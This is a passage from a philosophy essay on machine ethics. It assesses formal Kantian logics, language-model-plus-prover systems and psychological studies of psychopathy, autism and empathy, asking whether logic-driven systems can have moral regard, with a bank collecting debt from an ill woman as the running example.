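These entries are harder to make in the woman's case. Suppose the bank writes to her to get her to pay. Someone at the bank might give her payment a plus because she will owe less, in which case the letter counts as treating her as an end and is permissible, even if it makes her more ill. Someone else might give it a minus because she needs the money to live on, which makes the letter impermissible. Her father doesn't appear unless somebody adds him to the list of people. The program can draw the right conclusion from a good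 description of her situation, but it can't produce that description itself.

Lindner and Bentzen's model also leaves out consent. Kant objected to the false promise because the lender could not agree to it, but their version forbids it because the lender loses a hundred dollars. If the bank frightened the woman into paying by lying about a court judgment, and its goal counted as good for her, the model would permit the lie. This is a serious gap in a model of respect, since much of what people owe one another is to avoid managing each other's lives by trickery, even with kind intentions.

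### What the humanity model cannot derive

Kant also thought that people have a duty to help. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Alice is drowning and Bob doesn't rescue her. Neither reading forbids this, because he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle based on Kant's remark that people should further one another's ends as far as they can. It requires Bob to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals are good for the largest number of people, so he must save Alice.

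The added principle gives the right answer here, but the model records only whether something is good or bad for a person, not how good or bad. A robot that could either pull one person out of a river or cheer up two others would have to cheer up the two. A programmer could add numbers for the size of each benefit, but someone would have to choose the numbers.

Lindner and Bentzen concede that their model cannot handle one of Kant's cases. Bob has the talent to become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy himself. Kant thinks Bob has a duty to develop his talent. The model treats laziness and art alike, because both have goals that are good for Bob and neither harms anyone. Adding an audience that would enjoy his paintings would produce the right verdict for the wrong reason, because Kant says Bob owes it to himself to develop his talent. Lindner and Bentzen say they don't know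 what Kant means by advancing humanity, beyond people feeling happy. If readers cannot state a duty clearly, they are unlikely to be able to express it in logic.

### Testing the principle behind an act

The universal law formula seems easier to automate because it only requires checking whether a maxim would still work if everyone acted on it. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds the formula as an axiom to a deontic logic in which every obligation holds in some context. The system runs in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, as in "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money". Following Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, Singh counts a maxim as wrong if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on the maxim.

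The system derives that lying is impermissible and joking is permissible, without any premise about whether either is wrong. Singh assumes that if everyone said something false about a matter, nobody would believe it. Lying would then stop working, because a liar needs somebody to believe the lie. Joking would still work, because it doesn't depend on belief.

Singh also tries Kant's case of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argued that one may lie to him because he is himself lying by concealing his purpose. The program also derives that the lie is permissible, but according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use the assumptions taken from Korsgaard, which were too weak to produce a prohibition.

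Writing the formula as code also revealed a problem that Singh had not found in the literature. The formula leads to a contradiction if it applies to maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. Formal work can teach philosophers about problems like this one, which appear in cases few people would think to test.

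Singh's system passed eight tests of whether it behaves as a Kantian theory should, and did better than an earlier formalisation. One test required that obligations never contradict each other. A system that included both of the woman's duties, to her father and to the bank, might have failed that test.

### Proving that a false promise is wrong

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, goes further into what it means to will something. Olson objects to giving machines lists of rules such as "do not harm", because a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient would break them unless someone had written in an exception. Olson's logic instead judges an act together with its purpose. It relies on a few rules about rational agents, which in plain words are:

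- nobody wills something and also wills its opposite
- whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it
- whoever acts for a purpose must take the act to be a way of achieving it
- only someone who is alive can will anything

To test a maxim, the agent wills to act on it and wills that everybody with her purpose acts as she does. If willing both leads to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible.

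Olson's example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making Jan a false promise to repay a loan. The proof uses three background facts. Someone else also wants money to travel. A promise to repay gets money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The proof then runs roughly like this:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to get it.
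2. Someone else wants the money, so she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
3. Nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
4. So she wills a world in which promising gets nobody any money, herself included.
5. By acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise gets her the money.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so her maxim is impermissible.

Olson derives a moral prohibition on lying from an account of rational agency and three ordinary background facts, none of which is that lying is wrong. Kant's formula is the only moral principle in the derivation. This is more than Humean critics of reason might have expected, although a philosopher could dispute the account of agency.

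But the third background fact is much too strong, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. If we add the true statement that somebody has made a false promise, it follows that nobody believes promises to repay and that nobody can get money by promising. A borrower who sincerely promises to repay then falls into the same contradiction as Karli, so the logic implies that her borrowing is wrong just because someone else has lied. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies, and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most" to the logic. This might solve the problem, but someone would then have to specify how many liars it takes to ruin a practice.

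The logic also forbids Karli from murdering Jan, a rival for a job. If everyone murdered their rivals, somebody would murder Karli, and she could not hold the job securely. The verdict is right, but the proof rules out the murder because Karli's plan would stop working, not because Jan would die. Someone with regard for Jan would first consider what the murder does to her. A Kantian can reply that the humanity formula covers this, but then the universal law formula alone is not enough for regard for Jan.

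### Proving a duty to help

Prohibitions are the easier part for a Kantian logic. The woman also needs help, and Olson tries to prove that agents have a duty to give some. Karli's maxim is now never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Olson adds two background facts, that every agent wants time for leisure and that every agent needs somebody else's help to live. The proof goes as follows:

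1. Karli wills that everyone who wants leisure helps nobody.
2. Everyone wants leisure, so she wills a world in which nobody helps her.
3. She needs help to live, so she wills a world in which she is not alive.
4. She can will something only if she is alive, so she also wills that she is alive.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so her maxim is impermissible.

Line 3 depends entirely on the premise that every agent needs help. Olson defends the premise by pointing out that humans are finite creatures who need others to feed them as infants and treat them when they are ill, but the logic is meant for artificial agents.

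Olson's proof therefore fails for a machine without needs, which could also pass Kant's informal version of the test. If the machine draws power from its own solar panels and repairs itself, it keeps running when nobody helps it, so line 3 doesn't follow. If every agent were like this, a policy of never helping anyone would be permissible.

A defender might put humans in the imagined world too and restore the contradiction, but only by carrying over a fact from the actual world, that these people are alive. The argument starts from the premise that every agent wants leisure. Whoever wants leisure is alive, and humans whom nobody helps are not, so the machine would be willing that the humans are both alive and dead. Carrying facts over in this way also condemned the honest borrower, and it would make it wrong to play tennis for exercise if even one person who wanted exercise did something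 else. An argument that also condemns harmless acts like these can't be the reason for helping people.

The systems that banks use today need electricity and engineers, so they are not self-sufficient. If "alive" can mean "running", the premise may be true of them, and the proof would apply. Such a system's reason not to ignore the woman would then be that it would shut down in a world without help. If engineers made the system more independent, it would lose that reason, even though she needed help as much as before.

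### Helping someone for the sake of one's own leisure

The duty that Olson derives is also odd. In this logic, doing something for a purpose is obligatory if refraining from it for that same purpose is impermissible. Karli may not refuse people help in order to have leisure, so she must help someone in order to have leisure.

Taken literally, this is hard to obey, because helping people usually takes up free time. Suppose we add that helping gives Karli no leisure. Anyone who acts for a purpose must believe the act is a way to achieve it, so she can't rationally help people for the sake of leisure. Helping for that purpose is now impermissible as well as obligatory.

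Olson explains the duty more sensibly elsewhere, saying that an agent facing this kind of contradiction must adopt the end that willing requires. In Karli's proof, however, that end is being alive, so the duty still rests on something she needs for herself. Stocker's hospital visitor would have disappointed his friend even more if he had said he came for the sake of his own free time. Such a duty falls short of Kant's duty to make others' happiness one's own goal.

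Karli can also fulfil the duty by helping one person once. Olson follows Kant in treating it as a duty to help sometimes and to some extent, and Kantians generally allow people to choose whom to help and when. But a bank's system could meet such a duty by assisting another customer and leaving the woman to deal with her letters alone, so the duty gives her no claim to be helped herself.

One could rewrite the rule to make the other person's good the purpose, but the proof would then need a premise that other people's good matters to the agent. Lindner and Bentzen had to add a principle about benefiting people for much the same reason, so neither system derives concern for others from logic alone.

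### The agent who would rather do without help

The philosopher Barbara Herman addressed a human version of this problem in "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984). *Herman and Mutual Aid (I)* (2012), a post on a Kant blog, reconstructs her argument and raises some doubts about it.

Herman rejects the idea that people should help others as a kind of insurance. If they helped only because they might need help later, the duty would depend on how much risk they were willing to take. A rich, healthy person who was willing to risk going without help could reasonably decide not to help others. Kant's examples are supposed to give a reason that binds that person too.

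She then considers someone who would avoid the argument by giving up any goal that required another person's help, whom the post calls a "negative Stoic". If he wants to climb a mountain and finds that he needs a guide, he stops wanting to climb it. Herman replies that he does not control what will happen to him. He might one day need help even to keep to his policy, for example to resist a strong temptation, and then the policy would defeat itself. More fundamentally, she thinks there are goals that he cannot give up. People pursue their goals with their own abilities, with things, and with the services of others, and they cannot do without those services because their own abilities are limited. She calls such requirements "true needs".

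According to the post, this probably doesn't escape the insurance argument, since it still seems to recommend helping others because one will need help oneself. The post also describes the reply to the Stoic as inconclusive. Both doubts seem fair, but Herman's reply has some force against a human Stoic, who has to keep giving things up to stay independent and can never be sure of succeeding.

A machine with one modest goal, a secure supply of power and no temptations might be independent without giving anything up. Herman grounds the duty in the fact that we are dependent rational beings, so she has no reason to think it would bind a rational being that depended on nobody. Her argument and Olson's proof fail for such a machine at the same point. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a sufficiently logical machine would discover a duty to care for people. The machine might have to start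 with some concern for them, as Hume would have expected.

### A collection of cells

Olson raises a further difficulty, which affects prohibitions as well as duties to help. Someone has to formulate a maxim before the logic can test it. A user could describe the murder of Jan as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which would be true, and Olson admits that this maxim might pass. Any maxim that can't be proved permissible counts as impermissible, but this precaution doesn't help when a misleading description passes.

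The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this objection to Kant in 1958, saying that his rule about maxims was useless without some way of deciding which description of an act was relevant. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, discusses an example from Anscombe's earlier book *Intention*. A man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water, poisoning a household's water supply, and killing a group of war criminals. All these descriptions are true of the same movement, but the moral verdict depends greatly on which one we choose.

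Similarly, we could describe what the bank's system does as sending a standard letter, following its collection schedule, or demanding money from a woman who is too ill to deal with it. Maxims based on the first two descriptions would probably survive universalisation, but only the third description includes what is wrong with the act.

Singh discusses a case where the right description is less obvious. Critics of Kant worry about a man whose maxim is to marry another man to share their lives. The maxim seems to fail the test, since human reproduction would stop if every man did the same. Kantians answer that it leaves out the relevant circumstance, his love for the man he is marrying. Once the maxim includes his love, it passes. To see that this is the right maxim, a person has to know that people generally marry for love. People can also abuse the choice of description. "When my name is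 John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes because so few people have that name. Singh says that the system needs a way to exclude irrelevant circumstances and doesn't have one.

Herman's answer, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), is that people learn what she calls rules of moral salience, usually as children. These rules make people notice when something may be morally dangerous, so that they know which acts need a justification, but don't tell them what to do. A child who has learned the rules recognizes a murder without having to infer it from seeing someone destroy cells.

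O'Neill doubts that this rescues the categorical imperative. If people need rules of salience before they can use it, much of the moral judgment seems to come from those rules, and it is unclear how much Kant's principle adds. She also points out that Anscombe's objection applies to Anscombe's own side, the followers of Aristotle. They have to describe acts too, and saying that a virtuous person sees the right description does not explain how that person sees it.

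Vaccarino Bremner, in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, finds material for an answer in Kant, for whom we pick out the important particulars through reflective judgement. In reflective judgement, we look for a concept to fit a case instead of applying one we already have. On this view, noticing what matters could belong to reason, broadly understood, and need not be a feeling. But it still isn't deduction, which is what these programs can do.

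### Whether machines can learn what matters

Graff (2024) argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that present approaches cannot fully give machines moral sensitivity, which Graff defines as the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter. Drawing on several philosophers influenced by Aristotle, Graff describes this skill as closer to perception than to inference, and as something no finite set of rules can capture.

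The main example is a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. If he refuses, whether the robot should alert his family depends on how clearly he is thinking and what his family is like. A programmer might write a rule that the robot should alert them if they are appropriately concerned about his health, but every such rule replaces one judgement with another that is just as hard to write down. Here the robot would need further rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people can show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things.

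This is a strong objection to systems like Singh's and Olson's if they have to work unaided. Human judgement is imperfect too, but Graff argues that people can correct one another by pointing out what someone has overlooked. When a rule-based system makes a mistake, an engineer can only add another rule, which doesn't improve the system's general sensitivity.

Systems that learn from examples avoid this problem but may learn the wrong rule. Suppose the man must not eat gluten, and a robot learns to stop him buying bread. When gluten-free bread becomes available, the robot might stop him buying that too, because it has learned to react to the loaf's shape. A human carer would know the aim was to keep him healthy. Graff thinks humans generalise correctly because they share a biology and an upbringing, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. Machines have neither, so even a long record of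 good decisions gives people limited grounds for trusting the next one.

This argument is weaker against language models than against the systems Graff mainly had in mind. Graff says that people can't ask a neural network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. They can now ask a chatbot to do that, and it can explain why gluten matters and why a different loaf would be safe. The explanation might not reliably predict what the chatbot will do next time, but people no longer have to rely on statistics alone. It is harder to tell whether the explanation shows sensitivity or only imitates it well.

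Graff does not reject moral machines altogether. They may be suitable where people want impersonal decisions and can list nearly everything that matters, as hospitals try to do when they decide whom to treat first in a disaster. They are less suitable where officials need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over simple administrative mistakes. According to journalists and members of parliament, this happened partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

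Collecting the woman's debts seems to involve both kinds of decision. A program can safely freeze her account when the notice arrives, because the law lists the relevant facts. Deciding what to do about the card missing from the notice requires the discretion that the Dutch officials lacked.

### Letting a language model write the premises

A language model can describe a situation and a theorem prover can do the deduction. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) presents a system that works this way. It starts with some facts, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. A language model translates these into logic, and the theorem prover Isabelle looks for a proof. If the proof fails, the system gives the language model the point of failure and the model revises the explanation, up to three times.

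Farjami and colleagues tested the system on 103 pieces of reasoning, 47 of them from medical ethics or similar in form. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, reaching a valid explanation in about 78 per cent of cases. This result used a logic with the axiom against conflicting obligations, although they also tried more elaborate deontic logics.

In one case, a severely confused patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The conclusion to be proved is that one ought to give the treatment. According to the original explanation, the refusal is not an autonomous decision, so the reason to respect it no longer applies, while the benefit of treatment remains. Isabelle could not derive this conclusion from that explanation. In one logic, GPT-4o filled the gap by writing that the duty to promote the patient's wellbeing takes precedence when his refusal is not autonomous. In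 another, it wrote that such a refusal is not a valid reason against treatment.

The language model supplies missing premises, and some of them are moral ones. Both of these are sensible, but the first is that one duty outranks another, while the second is that one of the considerations doesn't count. The prover can confirm only that the conclusion follows once the premise is added, not that the premise is true.

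The conclusion was also fixed in advance, and the language model's task was to make the argument for it valid. This is reasonable for studying explanations but risky for deciding how to treat someone. If a bank entered the conclusion that it ought to send another letter, a language model could probably find a premise that implied it. The system checks that the premises don't contradict each other, but selfish premises can pass that check.

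Language models can also get the facts or the rules wrong before the prover starts. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law. In some of the tests, models had to turn the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program then worked out the answer. On the hard tax calculations, the best accuracy was 44.4 per cent. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones would probably do better.

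The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the scores. Dou and colleagues examined hard cases that three OpenAI models got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, the models had applied the wrong rule in more than 90 per cent of these cases. In the tax calculations, the most common mistake was encoding the facts wrongly, such as by misrecording who depended on whom. A valid proof would not correct either mistake.

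Graff's worry about combined systems therefore still applies. If fixed rules limit what information the learned part can use, the system will miss things that nobody foresaw. If the learned part can override the rules, people have to trust its judgement, which the prover cannot verify. Such a system also isn't strictly logic-driven, because the language model doesn't choose the premises by formal rules.

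It could still be better for the woman than a scoring program. A language model that read her bank statements might suggest that the monthly payment to an elderly man with her surname was support for her father, and a prover could then derive what followed from that. If the model overlooked the payment, the proof would look just as sound, but her debt adviser could read the list of premises and see that it left out her father.

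## What studies of human psychology show

Semler's robot, which acts morally without feeling anything, is imaginary, but some real people seem to lack one of the capacities in dispute, such as affective empathy or the ability to identify their own emotions. If even one of these people clearly has regard for others, then humans can have such regard without that capacity.

The opposite inference is weaker. If everyone without affective empathy treated others badly, affective empathy might be necessary for regard, but they might also lack something else that better explained their behaviour.

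Both inferences depend on measuring the right things. Someone who scores low on an empathy test may still have some empathy, and someone who gives the right answers about morality may not act on them. A debt collector can know that it is wrong to frighten a sick woman into paying and do it anyway. Most of these studies ask people what they think is right or what they would do, and few observe what they actually do.

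### The puzzle about autism

Philosophers have mostly compared autism with psychopathy. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt. Clinicians usually assess it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2. The threshold for psychopathy is often 25 or 30 points. Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication and often a strong attachment to routine. Clinical descriptions of both have mentioned a lack of empathy.

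Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, compares psychopathic and autistic people to defend Kant's account of moral agency against Hume's. Psychopathic people seem indifferent to morality, and this is commonly explained by their lack of empathy. But autistic people are also thought to lack empathy, and many of them care a great deal about doing what is right. Kennett concludes that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopathic people indifferent.

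The researchers Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith turned this into a puzzle, which Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, sets out as four statements that cannot all be true:

- Empathy is the only source of morality.
- People who have no empathy should have no morality.
- Autistic people lack empathy.
- Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett rejects the first statement. She thinks autistic people have what she calls "reverence for reason", which resembles Kant's respect for the moral law. They recognise that other people's interests give them reasons to act, even when they have trouble finding out what those interests are.

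Her evidence comes largely from autistic people's own accounts. The animal scientist Temple Grandin described building a mental library of "videos" of how people behave, which she replays to predict what someone will do. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described meeting a person who was sobbing with grief and couldn't answer questions. Sinclair could tell the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched.

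If Kennett is right, these cases suggest that a logic-driven system might be able to have ethical regard for people. Grandin's library serves much the same purpose as the database of human needs that Moor proposed for robots without empathy, and Sinclair's kind act came partly from inference.

But the story doesn't reveal why Sinclair acted. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, suggests three possible motives. Sinclair may have wanted to do the right thing, whatever it was, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or simply to comfort a person whose tears were moving. Only the first is reverence for reason. The philosopher Michael Slote thinks Kennett's examples look more like a wish to fit in or please people, though this seems an odd reading of someone trying to help a stranger who was too upset to be pleased.

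The wish to comfort the person would be a problem for Kennett, since it may well have involved feeling. Acting on that wish would still clearly show regard, even if the act lacked what Kant called moral worth, because Sinclair would have acted for the other person's sake.

### Two kinds of empathy, two patterns

Bollard also objects that Kennett uses "empathy" for two different abilities in her comparison. On Bollard's account, psychopathic people are good at perspective-taking but have little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse pattern.

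In one study, 25 psychopathic people and 25 others read stories and explained why the characters behaved as they did. To answer correctly, they had to infer what the characters were thinking, and the two groups did equally well. Other studies found that psychopathic people's bodies reacted unusually weakly to signs of distress in someone's face or voice.

In one study, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded emotionally as often as the others and went on to offer comfort. In a later study, autistic adults had difficulty working out from photographs what people were feeling, but once the researchers told them, they reacted emotionally in a similar way to everyone else. Bollard borrows Sinclair's description of the difficulty as "not understanding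 rather than not caring". In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues draw a similar contrast between people with many psychopathic traits and people with many autistic traits.

On this reading, we should give up the claim that autistic people lack empathy. Aaltola (2014), in *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, goes further and argues that affective empathy is the baseline of moral agency, on which other capacities build. Psychopathic people would then show that someone can reason well and still not be a moral agent. A logic-driven system that was good at perspective-taking would be like them, able to understand other people's perspectives but lacking affective empathy. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has called robots that follow moral rules without emotion "psychopathic" for this reason.

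However, the reversed pattern is not enough to support Aaltola's conclusion. If autistic people have affective empathy, they show that people can have regard for others despite difficulty with perspective-taking, but they can't show whether affective empathy is necessary for it. The case for its necessity then rests on psychopathic people, who are also impulsive, dishonest and self-centred, and any of these traits might explain why they treat others badly.

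Driver doubts that a Humean account of morality needs affective empathy. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first must hold back her empathy or it will overwhelm her, and nobody thinks this makes her less moral. Driver thinks what matters is that a person cares about others and can step back and ask whether her caring is biased or out of proportion. Autistic people do both, although they may lack information about what others want. Driver thus answers Kennett without making shared feeling essential. Her answer also makes the case of autistic people harder to apply to machines, because "caring" could mean either a steady goal or something felt, and the autistic people in these examples have both.

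### Whether psychopathic people know right from wrong

Aaltola and Kennett assume that psychopathic people are not moral agents. One explanation is that they never learned what makes an act morally wrong rather than merely against the rules.

The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 with a task designed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others, and the psychopathic group did not reliably draw this distinction. He argued that without empathy they could not see a victim's suffering as a reason in its own right, so every rule looked the same to them.

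The sample was very small, and the mistakes went in an unexpected direction. Someone who thinks hitting is wrong only because a rule forbids it should say that it is fine when the teacher permits it. Blair's psychopathic group tended to say that none of the listed acts would be acceptable, even with permission. Blair thought they said this because they were in custody and wanted to seem reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the result might equally mean that all rules seemed moral to them, and that attempts to repeat the study have only partly succeeded.

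Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later tried to remove the incentive to make a good impression. They told offenders that exactly half of the acts on the list were wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to pick those out. Psychopathy made no difference to how well the offenders did.

Levy doesn't accept that this shows intact moral knowledge. Under the new instructions, the offenders had to say which acts most people consider wrong, instead of which acts they considered wrong themselves. An anthropologist can correctly report which foods a community forbids without believing that it is wrong to eat them. Differences in intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in scores, as one might expect if the task was mainly to spot a pattern. Offenders with the most marked emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse.

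Levy's distinction matters for machines too, because a program that had read a great deal of moral talk could make such predictions without treating anything as wrong. As an account of psychopathic people, the distinction is still partly a guess. Levy expects that they would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to impress anyone, but this still needs testing.

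### Small differences in judgement

The largest body of evidence suggests that psychopathic people's moral judgements are not very unusual. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas about killing one person to save several. The others measured what kinds of reasons people give weight to, using tests based on the scale of moral development that Gilligan criticised.

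Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy had a correlation of .16 with unusual answers to the dilemmas and .10 with unusual answers on the tests of reasoning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first correlation means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences in people's answers. The second was so small that it could easily have arisen by chance.

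Even these figures may be too high. The average was .18 across published studies but .03 across unpublished ones. This suggests that journals may have favoured studies that found an effect, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. The results also varied widely, and in some samples people with more psychopathic traits gave the more conventional answers.

In the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice in this research and treated a willingness to kill one person to save more people as a sign of a moral deficit. A convinced utilitarian would score badly on this measure, so the larger of the two correlations may not reflect any failure to understand morality.

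A separate analysis of questionnaires about moral concerns found a somewhat larger difference. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether someone gets hurt, with a correlation of −.26. They may know that an act harms someone but give that harm less weight.

These findings count against the idea that people need normal emotions to tell right from wrong, at least when a questionnaire describes the case. But nearly normal answers don't show that psychopathic people treat others well, since psychopathy is associated with more crime and other harmful behaviour. Marshall and colleagues consider it possible that psychopathic people understand morality well enough but don't care to act on it.

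### From judging to choosing

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) tested that gap by asking 102 French students, for each of ten dilemmas, whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep.

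Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely than the others to say they would carry out the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The effect came from traits such as callousness, and impulsiveness made no difference.

This fits the view that feeling affects what people do more than what they judge. However, the effect on choice only just reached statistical significance, 91 of the students were women, and few if any would have counted as psychopathic. Saying "I would do it" on a form is also very different from doing it. One might even admire a student who acted on the judgement that saving 53 people was acceptable. The study shows that whether people judge an act acceptable can differ from whether they say they would do it, but it doesn't show which students would be safer to trust with such a decision.

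### Frightening someone without touching her

Most moral dilemmas involve death or injury, and nearly everyone has learned that killing is wrong. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) suspected that such dilemmas hide differences in moral judgment related to psychopathy, because people can remember a rule against hurting others without caring how the victim feels.

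In the first study, 40 people rated how acceptable it would be to say things like "You better watch your back" to someone. Those with more psychopathic traits found the frightening remarks more acceptable, but they gave about as much weight to physical harm as the other participants did.

For two further studies, with 39 and 51 people, Cardinale and Marsh wrote scenarios that separated fear from injury. In one, a stranger in a park laughs at you, and you throw a rock at him as hard as you can. There are four versions:

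- He sees the rock coming, and it knocks him out.
- He doesn't see it coming, and it knocks him out.
- He sees it coming and flinches, but you have aimed to miss.
- He doesn't see it, it misses as you intended, and he walks on without noticing.

The half of the participants with fewer psychopathic traits thought it worse to frighten the man than to miss him without his noticing. The half with more such traits saw no real difference between the two, though both halves thought it wrong to injure him. Those with more psychopathic traits knew that he was frightened, but they seem not to have treated his fear as a reason. Treating it as a reason is the second part of Semler's account of responsiveness to moral reasons.

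The finding is less reliable than it sounds. It appeared only when the researchers split participants into a half with higher psychopathic traits and a half with lower ones. When they used everyone's exact score, they found no significant relationship between psychopathic traits and judgements about causing fear in scenarios like the rock-throwing one. In the third study, even the comparison between halves narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The participants were mostly young people from around a university, not offenders.

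If the result holds up, it is very relevant to debt collection. A threatening letter does no physical harm, and no rule may forbid its exact wording, so whether a collector sends it depends on how much weight the collector gives to the reader's fear. Cardinale and Marsh mention a sex offender who, when asked about his victims' fear, answered, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". Véliz could use him as an example of someone who misses a moral reason because his own experience of fear misled him. But a person can still learn that others hate being frightened, and the offender's problem was that he evidently knew his victims were frightened and didn't mind.

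### The missing evidence for missing empathy

A 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence that psychopathic people lack affective empathy, an assumption behind the argument so far. The review, whose main results appear in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, covered 66 studies of 5,711 people. Researchers had assessed them with Hare's checklist and then tested their empathy, usually with questionnaires or by asking them to identify emotions in faces. Of 1,672 reported results, 89 per cent showed no significant relationship between psychopathy and empathy.

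The larger studies were better able to detect real differences but found slightly fewer than the smaller studies did, which suggests that some of the reported differences were false positives. The review's findings are a particular problem for clinicians, who use the checklist to assess lack of empathy, among other things. They had judged many of these people to lack empathy, yet the same people did about as well on the tests as everyone else.

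These results don't show that psychopathic people have normal empathy. Counting results gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and a study may find nothing because it was too small or used a poor test. Larsen and colleagues could not combine the results into a single estimate because more than a third of the studies left out necessary statistics. They also question whether many of the tests measure empathy properly. Naming the emotion in a photograph is closer to perspective-taking than to sharing the feeling, and people known for lying may not answer questionnaires about their own warmth truthfully.

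Still, Kennett, Bollard and Aaltola all rely on the claim that psychopathic people lack some kind of empathy. If that claim is false, psychopathy can't be used to show that a lack of affective empathy destroys moral concern. Psychopathic people might be able to feel what others feel but usually not let it affect what they do. That would be evidence against the view that giving a machine affective empathy is enough to make it treat people well.

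### Autism and trouble identifying one's own feelings

The claim that autistic people lack empathy has a similar weakness. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Someone with alexithymia may notice that her heart is racing but not know whether she is angry or afraid. Alexithymia affects about one in ten people in the general population and about half of autistic people. Several studies have found that where autistic people seem to have less empathy, the cause is alexithymia rather than autism itself.

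Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, asked 331 Italian speakers with no psychiatric diagnosis whether it would be appropriate to push a large person off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Participants with more alexithymia thought pushing was more appropriate, apparently because they felt less concern for the person they would push.

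Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, compared 25 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia. Participants rated how acceptable it would be to say each of 100 things to another person, such as "I bought you a present" or "I could easily hurt you". The groups gave similar ratings on average but seem to have reached them differently. Non-autistic people with more alexithymia were much more willing to accept upsetting remarks, and the correlation between alexithymia and unusual judgements overall was .72 in this group. There was no relationship between alexithymia and judgements in the autistic group.

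Brewer and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants may have relied on rules they had learned about what people should say. If so, Kennett was partly right, because some people can reach ordinary moral judgements without consulting their emotions, even if they have plenty of them. But the study didn't test whether the participants relied on such rules. Rating a remark as unacceptable is also easier than stopping oneself from making it during an argument.

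A second study complicates this. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) asked 15 autistic adults and 16 others whether they would carry out the harmful act in several dilemmas, including some that required pushing or otherwise attacking a person. The groups made similar choices. The autistic participants found every scenario more emotionally arousing than the others did, even scenarios unrelated to morality.

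Within the autistic group, alexithymia was associated with more willingness to do the harm and less concern for the victim. Autistic traits were associated with less willingness, apparently because participants found the situation so distressing to imagine. These effects may have cancelled out. But with only 15 people, a statistical model with that many parts can't be trusted much, and Brewer and colleagues had found no effect of alexithymia in their autistic group. Neither study supports the picture of autistic people as cold reasoners.

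Perspective-taking does seem to affect how people judge accidental harm. According to Patil and colleagues, several earlier studies found that autistic people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention but judge accidental harm more harshly than other people do. To excuse an accident, an observer has to keep in mind that the person meant no harm, despite seeing the damage. A bank's system has to do something similar when a customer misses a payment because she misread the date. If it can't infer what she intended, it may treat her like someone who is hiding money, even if it includes all the rules about fairness.

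### An objection from autistic writers

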